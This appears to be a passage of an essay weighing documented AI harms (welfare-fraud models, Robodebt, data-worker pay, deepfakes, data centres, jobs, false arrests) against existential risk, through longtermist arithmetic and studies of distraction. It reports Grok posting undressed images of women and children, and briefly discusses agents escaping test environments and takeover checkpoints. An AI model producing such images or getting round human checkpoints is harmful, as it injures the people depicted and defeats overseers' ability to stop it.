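The Dutch childcare benefits scandal harmed far more people. From 2013 the tax authority used a model that scored applications for the risk of error or fraud. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines* found that not having Dutch nationality raised the score. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but was not told why the model had picked them.

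The consequences were ruinous because the tax authority demanded the entire benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, if parents had failed to pay a small part of the childminding fee or couldn't document it. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, the data protection authority fined the tax authority for its unlawful use of nationality, and by 2025 the state had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims. These facts are no longer in serious dispute. It is less clear how much the model contributed to the harm, because investigators also targeted whole childminding agencies, many of whose clients had a migrant background, without needing a risk score.

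Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage without any machine learning. From 2015 the government divided people's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's 26 fortnights. Someone who earned 26,000 dollars in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including while on benefits, and received a demand for repayment. The government raised about 1.7 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Better software would not have helped, because the officials who ran the scheme doubted its legality from the start and the burden of proof fell on people who no longer had their payslips.

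Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and its partners described how the city had consulted experts and adjusted the model when it wrongly flagged too many migrants. In a live trial, the model wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch citizens instead, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city's precautions didn't produce a usable system, but they led it to drop the model before using it more widely.

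### Data workers

Besides writing and rating answers for chatbots, data workers label violent or sexual text so that a filter can recognise it. In 2023 Time magazine reported that Kenyans labelling such text for OpenAI through a contractor, Sama, took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Some workers described lasting distress from reading accounts of child abuse. Sama disputed parts of this account and said that it offered counselling. The pay was certainly low by Californian standards, but it was close to the local minimum for office work, so whether it was low for Nairobi is debatable. The gap between the workers' pay and OpenAI's rate doesn't depend on that comparison, though some of it covered Sama's other costs.

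DAIR's main contribution is the Data Workers' Inquiry, which it launched in 2024 with the Weizenbaum Institute and the Technical University of Berlin. The project pays data workers in countries such as Kenya, Venezuela and Germany to investigate their own workplaces and publish the results. They know about things that an outside interviewer would not think to ask about, such as how a supervisor discourages people from seeing the counsellor. Their reports are good evidence that these practices exist, but they can't show how common the practices are, because the participants chose to take part and have grievances.

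Arends and Cleary (2026), in *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers*, found a different problem after a year of interviews in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya. Companies that recruit people to train language models usually pay for each correctly completed task, and many recruits waited months without getting any tasks. The companies kept recruiting anyway, and on one day in May 2025 the platform Outlier had more than 42,000 jobs advertised on LinkedIn. Arends and Cleary think the companies recruit people they have no work for in order to look big to investors. Their best evidence for this motive is a blog post by a firm named Mindrift, which describes recruiting specialists in advance so that they are ready when a client asks. An ordinary staffing agency might do the same, so the motive is a guess, although the lack of work is well documented. Arends and Cleary deserve some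 trust as reporters, since they began with the theory that companies used job tests to collect free training data and abandoned it after eight months because it was wrong.

The harm here comes from contracts, since nothing about a language model requires its maker to pay by the task or to leave a moderator without proper psychological care.

### Sexual deepfakes

Deepfakes do harm because the technology works well. In 2019 the detection company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96 per cent were pornographic and made without the subject's consent. The company had a commercial interest in the problem and could count only the videos it found, but nobody has seriously disputed that women are the main victims. Making a deepfake took some skill then, but by 2023 boys in the Spanish town of Almendralejo could use an app to turn more than twenty schoolgirls' holiday pictures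 into nudes. A youth court later put 15 of the boys on probation. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, an American child protection charity, about one teenager in 17 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them.

The largest episode so far involved a leading AI company. Around New Year 2026, users of Musk's social network X asked its chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and the chatbot posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000, and its definition was broad enough to include people in underwear or swimwear, so the true number of fake nudes was lower. But the episode resulted from a product decision, since other companies' image programs could make similar pictures and mostly refused, and X restricted the feature once governments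 began to threaten the company.

Laws have followed fairly quickly. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The law does little about programs that people run on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request.

### Power, water and air

The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and expected that to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this. The figures are based on surveys and equipment sales because companies don't publish the consumption of individual sites. Demand is also much more concentrated in some places than the global share suggests. In Virginia, data centres use about a quarter of the electricity.

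It is disputed whether data centres raise other people's electricity bills. The official monitor of the largest American electricity market attributed to data centres $9.3 billion of the cost of a single auction for future generating capacity, and suppliers pass those costs on to households. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that average prices had tended to rise less in states where demand had grown most, because more customers shared the cost of the grid. Both findings can be right, because new demand can hold prices down while the grid has spare capacity and push them up once that runs out.

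Water is the weakest part of the critics' case. The journalist Karen Hao, whose reporting many of the critics rely on, wrote in her 2025 book *Empire of AI* that a planned Google data centre in Chile would use about a thousand times as much water as the surrounding town. The comparison was based on a mix-up of units, which she corrected after a blogger pointed it out. Google says that a typical text request to its Gemini chatbot uses about five drops of water, but it chose the method and left out the water that power stations use. A data centre can still strain a dry town's water supply, but whether it does depends far more on the site and the cooling system than on any global total.

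The evidence on local air pollution is better. In 2024 Musk's company xAI built a data centre in south-west Memphis, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown, and installed as many as 35 gas turbines without air permits, relying on an exemption for temporary equipment. The county granted permits for 15 in July 2025. University of Tennessee researchers found that peak levels of nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, had risen by 79 per cent close to the site. The city's tests found no dangerous levels, but they left out ozone, the pollutant that worries local campaigners most. Nobody has yet shown an effect on residents' health, and one would be hard to isolate because the area already had a refinery and a power station. The model accounts for the demand for power, but xAI chose to use turbines when it could have waited for a grid connection.

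### Jobs

Economists disagree most about employment. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses records from America's largest payroll company. They sorted occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and followed employment by age. Among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs, such as programming and customer service, employment had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations were unaffected.

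The fall in young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI might have nothing to do with AI, because technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared young people in exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm in the same month, since a firm that was short of money should have cut both. The decline remained, mostly in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them. This method can't exclude a shock that affected particular occupations across many firms, such as a general retreat from hiring junior programmers after the boom.

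Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution looked at the whole labour market instead. In October 2025 they reported that the mix of occupations had not changed much faster since ChatGPT's release than it did after the arrival of computers or the internet. The Danish records showed no effect on pay or hours either. These results don't rule out losses among people in their early twenties in exposed occupations, who are a small enough part of the workforce that their losses could be real and still barely change the total.

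Employers decide whether to cut junior staff, whatever the model can do, and payroll records can't show whether software has replaced those workers or managers have only used it as an excuse for the cuts.

### Why nobody can count the harms

In The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), reporters used records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations to show that hundreds of Americans had been arrested after a facial recognition match, and that many never learned software was involved. The known false arrests are therefore mostly those in which the victim found a good lawyer. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project put their number at 16 or more in September 2026. No one can calculate a rate from that minimum because American police don't publish the total number of searches.

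Judging a harm also requires a comparison with what happens without the technology. Police arrested innocent people because of mistaken eyewitnesses long before computers, so a fair test of face recognition would measure whether it makes such arrests more or less common. Nobody has done that study. For welfare decisions, the comparison would be with caseworkers' own prejudices, which Amsterdam measured and most governments don't.

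Lists of incidents can't fill the gap. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that researchers often cite, relies on news reports, and it counts the hundreds of arrests described by the Post as one incident, the same as a single car crash. Its yearly totals rise when journalists take an interest and miss anything journalists don't hear about. Police forces could improve the evidence cheaply by logging every search and telling every defendant about it.

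## Why should present harms come before future catastrophes?

Nobody can say exactly how many people AI systems have harmed, but those people exist. The critics think this gives them a claim on researchers that the victims of a predicted catastrophe lack. None of the critics sets out the argument step by step, but their writings supply these premises:

1. Present harms are certain, while extinction caused by AI is speculation.
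2. One can name the victims of present harms, and they have claims on those who harmed them.
3. Researchers can test remedies for present harms, but not remedies for a machine that nobody has built.
4. A speculative harm, if it is large enough, can justify anything.

If effort is also scarce, research and regulation should deal with present harms first.

In a 2023 essay for *Scientific American*, Hanna and Bender contrast present harms with an "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) turns this contrast into a ranking, with bias, job losses and concentrated power on level one and speculative risks on level two. The evidence for present harms is better. Even *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which takes existential risk seriously, cites more than 1,000 recorded cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. But stronger evidence for a harm doesn't make it more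 important. A homeowner has no evidence that her house will burn down, but she insures it because she would lose so much if it did. She does know roughly how often houses burn, though, and nobody has a comparable record for human extinction.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", replied that month in a statement published by DAIR (2023) that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbot output, to have a say. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell called ignoring such harms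 "a privilege that some of us don't have".

This is the best part of the argument, because it doesn't depend on adding up benefits. A company that underpays its data workers can't settle the debt by giving the money to a better cause. But only the company owes that debt, not a foundation that has harmed nobody or a doctoral student choosing a topic. People also have claims against those who endanger them. A drunk driver wrongs the pedestrians he narrowly misses, so if AI companies are putting everyone's lives at risk, everyone alive today has a complaint against them.

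People can check whether remedies for present harms work, as the second test after "Gender Shades" did. Safety researchers can also test partial remedies for future catastrophes, for instance by checking whether closer monitoring catches agents that leave a closed test environment, but they have to judge whether the results would hold for a far more capable system. This difference is a good reason to expect faster progress on present harms, but it is weak evidence of how much each problem matters.

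Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired effective altruism, credits Torres in *The hinge of history* (2021) with observing that thinking in terms of extinction can "shrink" other problems "to almost nothing" while excusing nearly any step that improves humanity's odds of survival. Singer recalls that Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of the future to justify their crimes, though he doesn't suspect today's longtermists of wanting atrocities.

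Gebru heard a mild version of this reasoning in 2015. She told Duran that she had asked Elon Musk why he feared AI, and whether climate change wasn't the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Her question was partly about a future catastrophe too, although climate change, unlike an AI takeover, is already killing people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, records five speakers who ranked threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons above an AI takeover.

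### The longtermist calculation

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, imagines that Earth supports a billion people for another billion years. If each lives a hundred years, 10^16 people (ten million billion) are still to come. He concludes that lowering the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives.

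The philosopher William MacAskill asks readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, one after another. He argues that they would then care a great deal about the future, because that is where "almost everyone lives". Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, makes the case for urgency in *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six, and the chance of one caused by AI at one in ten. He gets the second figure by multiplying a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by a 20 per cent chance that it ends in catastrophe.

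Suppose that a funder can afford one of two projects. Option A helps 1,000 people for certain. Option B slightly lowers the risk of human extinction. To compare them, treat each person helped by A as a life saved, which is generous to A because few of the harms in question are fatal. The expected value of B is

expected lives saved = cut in the probability of extinction × number of lives at stake

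| Cut in extinction risk | Counting the 8 billion people alive today | Counting 10^16 future people |
|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 8 | 10 million |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |

If B cuts the risk of extinction by one in a billion, the choice depends on whether future people count. A does 125 times as much good as B if they don't, but B does 10,000 times as much as A if they do. If B cuts the risk by one in a million, it does more good either way, so even a person who cares only about people alive today should choose it. For that person, the two options are equal at one in eight million. Musk's answer to Gebru also makes sense on Bostrom's figures. A climate disaster that killed a billion people but left humanity able to recover would be only as bad as a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction. If only today's eight billion people count, it would be as bad as a one-in-eight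 chance.

With 10^16 lives at stake, B beats A even if it lowers the risk by only one in a trillion. This ought to worry longtermists, because their conclusion would hold even if their estimate of the risk reduction, which nobody can measure, were a thousand times too high. Almost any project that claims to help prevent extinction would then beat A. Some of those projects would probably make things worse, as the critics say of companies that build powerful AI in order to make it safe. If B has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, it loses four-fifths of its expected value, leaving two million lives on Bostrom's count and fewer than two on the other count.

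### Do people who may never be born count?

Many people think it is good to make lives better but neither good nor bad to create extra happy people. Philosophers call this the intuition of neutrality. On this view, extinction is terrible for those who die, but the 10^16 possible future people who would never be born don't count as a loss. People who do get born still count, so a child born in 2090 into a ruined country can complain about what we did.

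The philosopher John Broome has shown a problem with the intuition that it doesn't matter whether extra people exist. If having a child with a good life is exactly as good as having no child, and so is having a child with an excellent life, then the good life and the excellent life must be equally good, which is absurd. Defenders answer that some outcomes can't be ranked so precisely. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill argue that even someone who holds this intuition has reason to care about steering the development of superintelligence, because it could keep the people who will exist from having bad lives, which matters on any plausible moral view.

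In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary rejects such comparisons altogether. She argues that adding up wellbeing from no particular point of view hides the history that makes a situation unjust, such as who took whose land. She also objects that longtermists rank climate change below AI because some humans would survive it, even though most of the people it is already killing were left exposed by earlier injustice. Her argument is a serious objection to treating reparations as just another way of producing welfare. It is less helpful for setting a health budget, because a minister who refuses to compare the options still has to decide how to spend the money.

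### How long is the future?

The value of preventing extinction also depends on how long humanity would survive afterward. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts the longtermists' moral assumptions but criticizes their arithmetic. Bostrom's figure requires humanity to survive for ten million centuries. To have even a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent.

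If the risk of extinction is the same in every century, r, then humanity can expect to last about 1/r centuries if it survives this one, counting this century as the first. With r at 20 per cent, that is five centuries. At eight billion lives per century, Option B's one-in-a-billion cut in risk is then worth 40 lives instead of ten million. With r at 1 per cent it is worth 800, and Option A is still better.

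Thorstad makes similar corrections to a well-known estimate of the cost of preventing extinction by disease. In the estimate's most optimistic version, each year of life saved costs between 13 cents and $5. Thorstad adds a 20 per cent risk per century from all causes and assumes that today's spending protects only this century, which raises the cost to between $250 and $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. But when he lowers the background risk to 1 per cent, the cost falls to between $13 and $50, and preventing extinction is again the cheaper way to save a year of life.

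High estimates of risk can weaken the longtermist case. Writing for the Oxford Uehiro Centre, Thorstad says that on one version of his model, anyone who thinks existential risk is 100 times greater than he does should be 100 times less enthusiastic about reducing it. Longtermists can reply that the danger is temporary. They argue that if humanity survives the arrival of AI and engineered diseases, later centuries may be much safer and the future very long. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. It might be true, but then the case for putting extinction first depends on a forecast about centuries for which nobody has data.

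### The case for people alive today

None of this affects an argument that leaves future generations out. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley, two researchers sympathetic to longtermism, concede that the longtermist argument would justify too much. A government that took it seriously would cut pensions and medical care to pay for projects such as underground colonies of survivors, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method American agencies use to decide whether a safer road is worth its price.

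Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people. From Ord's figures for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they derive a 17 per cent risk over the next century, or about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. This gives the average American roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety research, that would cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the decade's risk by 0.1 percentage points, saving 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, and with a steep discount for the delay, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, or $517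 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The weak point in Shulman and Thornley's argument is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they don't measure. They ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They also allow only up to $10 billion for AI and spend most of the rest on disease, so we can't infer much from the total about whether AI safety research is worthwhile. By their own cautious figures, that research would need to lower the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by about two in 100,000 to repay $10 billion in benefits to living Americans. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in ten might find this easy to believe, but someone who thinks the feared machine is a fantasy won't, even if the two agree about future generations.

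American politicians mostly use this second kind of argument. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Hinton in November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Hinton thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) reports that he means within 30 years. Even a hundredth of his lower figure would mean eight million deaths on average among people alive now. But a funder also needs to know how much of that danger a particular project would remove.

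### Tiny chances and unreliable estimates

Longtermists face the awkward question of whether a tiny chance of an enormous gain should outweigh a certain good. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the view that it should. In a 2009 dialogue, Bostrom himself described an unarmed mugger who persuades the philosopher Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a big enough reward.

Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view, but reply that refusing to be fanatical has implausible consequences too. Given a choice between certainly rescuing 1,000 people and a 99.9 per cent chance of rescuing 10,000, most people would accept the small risk. The same trade can be repeated, each time multiplying the lives by ten and the probability by 0.999. After about 21,000 steps, the chance of success is less than one in a billion. Anyone who accepted every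 step should prefer this gamble to the certain rescue, and anyone who refuses has to say at which step the trade became a bad one. The argument is clever, but it soon needs more lives than physics allows in any future. It shows that a general rule against tiny chances is hard to state, but gives no reason to trust any particular estimate of one in a billion.

The estimates themselves are poor. Lila Ibrahim, the chief AI readiness officer at Google DeepMind, told Fortune that giving a probability of extinction is "just guessing", though she added that it is "not zero" (Basir, 2026). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on how likely various AI risks were to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. For one risk their average was 12.8 per cent, with a confidence interval from 8.9 to 18.1. The interval measures only how precisely the survey captured the experts'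 opinions, which could still be wrong.

The critics also object to who estimates the risks. The DAIR statement says that decisions about AI should not be left to technology leaders, or to academics who depend on Silicon Valley money, and that the people most affected should take part. The public has every right to a say in whether to run the risk of an AI takeover, even though a gig worker is no better placed than Hinton to estimate how likely one is.

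Uncertainty about AI's dangers doesn't favour the critics either. On NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), Thomas Dekeyser, who teaches at the University of Southampton, warned against discussing speculative risks instead of what AI is already doing. Asked about users who might be trying to develop biological weapons, he said he didn't know whether AI could yet be used in such destructive ways. His answer was honest, but not knowing is no reason to put the danger second. Evidence could still settle part of the dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the main arguments for an AI catastrophe weaken, immediate harms gain priority, as do poverty and climate change.

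### One chance to get it right

Safety researchers' best answer to the demand for testable remedies is that extinction can't be repeated. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that if superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence, people will probably get only one chance to respond correctly. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter the DAIR statement attacked, but most of his co-authors are university philosophers, and their arguments should be judged on their merits.

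Present harms can also be irreversible. Kimberlee Williams can't get back the six months she spent in jail, but society can learn from her case and change how police use face recognition. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, which is a good reason to do some work in advance. But this argument can't establish how likely extinction is, and people can imagine any number of disasters that could happen only once.

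Some sceptics say there will be time to act later. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from checkpoints. Before a machine could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give it resources or weapons, and fail to switch it off, and they could stop at each point. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues agree that people have real opportunities to stop before a superintelligence exists. They doubt the later checkpoints, because a system better than people at planning and persuasion could get round them. Their doubt partly follows from how they define superintelligence. The Hugging Face attack is more persuasive evidence that the later checkpoints can fail, since OpenAI was slow to stop agents that were far from superintelligent.

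If the earliest checkpoints are the reliable ones, some of the work has to be done early, but how early depends on the forecast of when the danger will arrive. Two speakers in *Why They Disagree* argue that if the danger is centuries away, people living closer to it will be better placed to deal with it. That argument is weaker now that the Riemann hypothesis has been proved much sooner than expected.

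### Does anyone have to choose?

Longtermists usually argue about where additional money should go, because the first people to work on a problem tend to achieve the most. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case concerns the value of additional resources in a small set of decisions. That case is compatible with spending most of the world's money on other things. Ord points out that the body overseeing the worldwide ban on biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. The same reasoning can favour the critics, since three large companies improved their products after a study as small as "Gender Shades". As more money goes into AI safety, an extra grant there achieves less, and work on neglected present harms becomes a better use of funds. Moral philosophy can't determine which field is more neglected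 now, because that depends on their budgets.

Some measures would reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe. Singer wants people who worry about extinction to favour measures that also help people now and in the near future, such as education and escape from poverty, because these do good even if the worry is mistaken. In AI, making companies liable for damage would help a wrongly arrested person and also give a laboratory a reason to guard its agents. Swoboda and colleagues examine a bolder version of this idea, which they call the argument from human frailty. According to this argument, AI can destroy humanity only through human failings such as greed, carelessness or bad regulation, and since there are good reasons to correct those anyway, hardly anyone needs to study machine takeovers. Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers may have to study takeovers to find out which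 failings matter most, and that nobody has shown why both kinds of work can't go on at once.

The remedies do differ in places. Swoboda and colleagues mention cleaning biased and toxic text out of training data, which may help people now but do nothing to prevent extinction. A regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between police departments and laboratories, and a researcher can write only one thesis at a time. The regulator has reason to give special weight to the claims of people whom officials or companies have already wronged, because enforcing such claims is part of its job. The researcher can reasonably choose either problem.

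## Does talk of extinction draw attention and money away from present harms?

Many critics say that work on extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. If it didn't, someone could rank present harms first and still not mind other people studying extinction. In 2023 Meredith Whittaker called warnings of extinction a "ghost story" that was hijacking attention from the problems regulation needs to solve, and Joy Buolamwini said that they diverted money and lawmakers' time. Gebru made a similar case in *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. After Jacob Coxon's resignation, Lennard (2026) complained in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption means asking people to ignore data centres and AI in war.

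If extinction talk distracts from present harms, it should make the public worry less about them, newspapers cover them less, funders spend less on them, and governments do less about them.

### Public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first prediction in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants, each of whom took part in only one. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

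One group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about its immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

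The extinction headlines alarmed people, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how much the extinction group's ratings of present harms differed from the control group's.

| Rating of present harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
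|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some differences will appear significant by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the rise of 0.18 in Study 1 remained statistically significant, and it goes against the critics, because people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that favours the critics. Its corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but there was no fall in Study 3, which was larger and used the same question.

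The claim that talk of extinction does "not distract" from present harms is still stronger than the results support. Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Their participants read five headlines once, which is very different from reading alarming news for months. Participants could also rate every harm as serious without having to choose between them, while the critics' complaint is about limited resources, such as a minister's time. In the earlier studies Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and to sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but they base their conclusion on the three ratings. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly treats the experiments as evidence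 against distraction in individuals that leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

Campaigners have found that warnings of extinction are not a very good way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They concluded that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health, and that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting mobilisation. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations that want the public to be concerned, so they had good reason to report any message that worked.

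Coxon's warning may have changed this. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that the warning drew 142 million views on X in about a day and a half, and that the backlash against AI had until then centred on lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. Nobody has repeated the Zurich experiments since. But the distraction claim is probably false for the public in 2024.

### News coverage

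*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) has the best count of news stories. It covers 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described some negative effect of AI. They were published between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the first big wave of extinction warnings in spring 2023. The language model GPT-4o sorted the effects into categories, and an article could fall into several.

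| Subject | Share of articles (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6 |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9 |
| of which discrimination | 13.0 |
| Existential risks | 7.2 |
| Environmental risks | 1.9 |

Discrimination received nearly twice as much coverage as existential risk, and the environment only about a quarter as much. Critics concerned mainly about data centres therefore had a better case than those concerned mainly about bias. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles and the environment in 0.7 per cent, compared with 6.8 and 2.4 per cent for left-leaning outlets.

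These figures are rough. Because of paywalls and dead links, Allaham and colleagues could read only about a quarter of the articles they had selected. In a test against human judgement, GPT-4o put about 15 per cent of the effects in a plainly wrong category. The count also gives equal weight to a front-page story and a passing mention. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos sorted articles from six countries into a different set of categories. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 37.3 per cent of the American articles and failures of AI safety in 20 per cent, but the safety category includes both extinction and ordinary malfunctions. Articles in that category tended to be about the end of humanity in right-leaning outlets and about chatbots with weak safeguards in left-leaning ones.

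Even exact figures for each subject's share of AI coverage wouldn't show that one had displaced the other, because total coverage has grown enough for both to increase. According to *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), articles about AI risks of any kind made up 0.31 per cent of the Wall Street Journal's output in 2016 and 7.70 per cent in 2025. If half of the 2025 articles had been about extinction, which is far more than Allaham and colleagues' figures suggest, the other half would still have made up 3.85 per cent of the newspaper's output, about 12 times the 2016 share for all AI risks.

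Both counts stop almost two years before Coxon resigned. At the end of September, a Los Angeles Times columnist wrote in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the doom story, and that such warnings distract from environmental damage and job losses. The claim about coverage is an impression, but a plausible one for those weeks. The news also gave the columnist and Lennard an occasion to write about data centres.

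### Money

No reliable total exists for spending on either AI safety or AI ethics. Companies don't publish the budgets of their safety teams. Law professors, sociologists and journalists do much of the work on present harms, and no one would record their salaries as AI spending. Foundations announce sums that cover different numbers of years.

The published grants don't look like a transfer of money from work on present harms to work on extinction risk. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That August the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. It gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, after $570,000 over five. Ford's annual support rose by about two-thirds for DAIR and nearly fourfold for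 the League. Foundations take months to decide, so Ford may have settled on these grants before the statement appeared. But later pledges were larger. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised $500 million over five years to make AI serve people and communities.

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which grew out of effective altruism and now calls itself Coefficient Giving. In early 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. Neither this figure nor the $500 million represents all the funding in its field, so their ratio would tell us little about how the fields compare. Safety funding also displaces work on present harms only if the donor would otherwise have paid for that work. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder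 of Facebook, and there is no particular reason to think he would have given it to DAIR.

Public spending is a better example for the critics. In 2023 the British government gave its new taskforce on the safety of the most advanced models an initial £100 million. The same year it offered £400,000 for projects to tackle bias in AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since the £100 million also covered computing power and several years' work, and the equality and data protection regulators handle discrimination using their ordinary budgets. Still, both sums came from one budget, and a minister decided how to divide it.

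Researchers' time is easier to measure than money. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords and then a language model to identify work on safety or ethics. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. The sample slightly favors ethics, because two of the three specialist conferences in it are ethics meetings. The safety count also overstates research on extinction, because their definition of safety includes work such as making programs robust to unusual inputs. These counts give no evidence that safety research had taken resources from ethics research, but they don't show what ethics researchers would have done with more money.

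### Laws

Officials did start to talk about extinction. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* points out that American documents from 2016 and European ones from 2021 don't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the extinction statement in a speech. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to an editorial in Nature that wanted less talk of doomsday, notes that the question had also reached the White House and 10 Downing Street.

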